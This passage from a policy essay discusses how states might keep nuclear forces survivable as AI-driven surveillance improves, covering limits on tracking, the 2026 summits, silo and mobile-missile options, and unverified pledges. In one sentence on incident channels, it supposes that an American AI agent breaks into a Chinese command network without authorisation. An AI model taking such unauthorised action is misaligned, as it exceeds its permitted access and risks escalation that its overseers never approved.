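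Pakistan would want any limit to cover India. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during the two countries' 2025 war. A deal between the United States, Russia and China would not restrict Indian surveillance. North Korea's force is small and exposed, and the United States and its allies would be unlikely to agree to protect it. But a cap on the number of satellites might protect it unintentionally. Satellites circle the whole Earth, so the cap would lengthen the gaps in coverage over North Korea as well as over China. A limit on how often satellites scan Russian and Chinese deployment areas would not have this effect, so the United States might prefer it.

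### What the 2026 summits produced

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the White House calls "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November.

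Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI. Lonergan therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They could be useful by that standard. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese command network without authorisation, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for the start of an attack. But neither government would report its tracking of the other's launchers as an incident, because that tracking is deliberate and routine.

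The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The last of the four points in their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It does not mention AI or surveillance and places no limits on weapons. Trump and Xi's separate understanding about human involvement in military decisions does not restrict surveillance either.

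In the Reuters report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) say that the leaders gave no time frame for the dialogue, although Trump had wanted nuclear arms control to be a central topic. Putin conceded that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Kimball welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy". The promise of dialogue still matters a little because China has often refused such talks. The three governments could choose to use it to discuss how to keep their forces survivable.

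### Protection without an agreement

A state that cannot get a limit on surveillance, or does not trust one, can protect its forces on its own. FPRI identifies such measures as a cause of arms races, since one way to offset better tracking is to build more weapons. But the effects of the possible responses differ considerably.

| Response | Crisis stability | Arms-race stability |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads on existing launchers | Worse: each launcher becomes a more valuable target | Worse: a rival may see preparation for a first strike |
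| More silos | Mixed: harder to destroy them all, but still a reason to fire before impact | Worse: a rival needs more weapons to cover them |
| Mobile launchers | Better once they disperse, though dispersal may cause alarm | Better if they stay hidden; worse if the owner must keep adding more |
| Submarine patrols | Better while the submarines stay hidden | Fairly good, though they encourage spending on submarine hunting |
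| Launch on warning | Worse: a false alarm could start a war | Mixed: it needs few extra missiles but may lead a rival to copy it or build faster weapons |

Putting more warheads on each launcher helps if some launchers survive. Four surviving launchers could deliver 12 warheads if each carried three, compared with four if each carried one. But an attacker could also destroy three warheads by hitting one launcher. According to Asia Times, the Carnegie Endowment has warned that the end of New START might lead Washington to put several warheads on missiles that now carry one, which would make their silos more tempting targets.

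Building more silos forces an attacker to use more weapons. Air University's *Mobile Nuclear Posture, CONUS Deployment Constraints, and Movement Security* summarises Adsit's argument that dispersed American silos are survivable enough because an enemy must commit at least one warhead to each. At two warheads per silo, China's 320 silos would absorb 640 American warheads, or about 41 per cent of the number that New START allowed. The conventional cruise missiles that Snyder discusses weaken this argument because an attacker could use them against silos without using its nuclear warheads. But a cruise missile flying at the speed of an airliner would take more than two hours to cover 2,000 km, and the silos' owner might detect it and launch first. CSIS concludes that by concentrating on silos, China has left its force much more vulnerable to a disarming strike than its size suggests.

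Interceptors could also defend missile silos, which would reduce the pressure to launch early. Glickman's *Missile Defense of the ICBM Leg* proposes this and considers it cheaper and less controversial for the United States than mobile missiles. A rival might worry that the same interceptors could later protect cities, a concern both the United States and the Soviet Union had before the ABM Treaty.

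Some American analysts want mobile missiles anyway. According to Asia Times, Ryan Christenson argued in a May 2024 paper for Lawrence Livermore's Center for Global Security Research that the United States should reconsider them as a hedge against facing two nuclear peers and against technologies that might expose its submarines. He expected a mobile force to complicate an enemy's targeting and reduce the pressure to launch on warning. The Heritage Foundation (2024) describes missiles with up to three warheads moving along randomised routes deep inside the country, and says they would be virtually impossible to track and destroy in real time. This assumes that an enemy could not retarget its own missiles in flight.

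Mobility could also allow a smaller force. *Rethinking the US strategic triad* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) outlines a force of 300 American land-based missiles, 150 of them mobile, in place of the present 400. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of the missiles in silos, 40 of the present 400 would survive. The smaller force would keep 15 silo missiles, and would match the present total if just 25 of its 150 mobile missiles, or one in six, also survived. But mobile missiles depend on the kind of concealment that AI threatens, so deploying them would give the United States a new reason to want limits on tracking. It would also have to overcome the public opposition, cost and complexity that ended earlier American plans for mobile missiles.

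Submarine patrols are the best of these measures for crisis stability, as long as submarines remain hard to detect. China seems to be investing in them, and test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. Their weakness is that they concentrate a deterrent in a few vessels. For a state that, like Britain, may have only one submarine at sea, a collision or a lost radio link could do as much damage to the deterrent as an attack.

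Launch on warning is an inexpensive alternative to concealing missiles, and the United States has long relied on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) recounts that as improved Soviet missiles made American silos vulnerable, Washington kept its missiles ready to launch within the 30 minutes before an attack would arrive. Leaders would have had only a fraction of that time to assess the warning and decide whether to launch. A limit on surveillance could make this posture less necessary for a state with mobile launchers, but it would not help a state that keeps most of its missiles in silos. Kimball recommends that nuclear states move away from prompt retaliation in any case.

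Mobile launchers and submarines can improve stability without an agreement. Their main advantage over a treaty is that they do not depend on a rival's honesty. A limit on surveillance would be most useful as a supplement to them.

### What might be feasible

*The Standstill Conundrum* predicts that the main nuclear powers will lose their concealment at about the same time, because they will all keep up in the race for sensors and AI. Gottemoeller calls this "transparency parity" and sees it as a shared problem that they might negotiate over. Gottemoeller argues that military responses alone would not be enough, because some weapons always get through defences, but also considers a perfectly timed strike on dispersed forces far-fetched. The essay proposes a pledge not to target second-strike forces, secure communication between leaders, and continued limits on offensive weapons to guard against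 breakout.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that rival states will develop these capabilities at the same time. If one state gets years ahead, it will have little interest in a limit during the period when its rival most needs one. By the time the rival catches up, nuclear forces may already be so hard to hide that a limit would protect little. This suggests negotiating early, while neither side knows who will lead. But that uncertainty also makes governments want to keep their options open, so an agreement may be hard to reach when it would be fairest.

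Perry World House set out a more modest agenda in November 2026. It doubts that the superpower model suits three nuclear peers and warns that domestic politics could block a treaty. It sees more promise in measures where AI and nuclear weapons overlap, because concern about AI has already created some momentum for cooperation. Its new project will look for short-term and long-term measures that both Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.

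Two of its arguments bear on surveillance. The first is that rapid progress in AI matters less than how quickly armed forces can absorb it, so agreements reached now would govern capabilities that take years to settle. This is more convincing for the whole targeting chain than for the software. An agency could install a better detection program overnight, but connecting it to missile crews and training them to act on its results would take much longer. The second argument is that an agreement could refer to the partly public standards and testing practices that already exist for commercial AI. These might help with warning systems, but less with programs that find launchers, because each side would want to keep its own program's performance secret.

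### When an unverified pledge has value

A pledge that nobody can check may still change what a rival believes, but only if a state that planned to cheat would be less likely to make it than a sincere one. Suppose state B thinks there is an even chance that its rival, A, will restrain its tracking. If A would sign a pledge 90 per cent of the time when sincere and 80 per cent of the time when planning to cheat, its signature raises B's confidence only to 53 per cent. If signing had serious enough drawbacks that A would sign only 30 per cent of the time when planning to cheat, B's confidence would rise to 75 per cent.

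Pledges that are easy to make can have other uses. They help when both sides want to coordinate and need to agree on what to do, as with rules for reporting an accident. Like a declaration of human control, a public promise also gives officials and rivals a standard to hold a government to. None of this requires B to give up its protections, so B loses little if the promise is false. B puts itself in danger if it disarms, stops dispersing its launchers or cancels a new submarine because of a statement it cannot check.

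A government could make its pledge more credible by visibly giving up some of its surveillance capability. The United States could, for example, cancel some of the vehicle-tracking satellites that it plans to launch from 2028. China and Russia could see that those satellites had never reached orbit, although they still could not see what American software was doing with the images it continued to receive.
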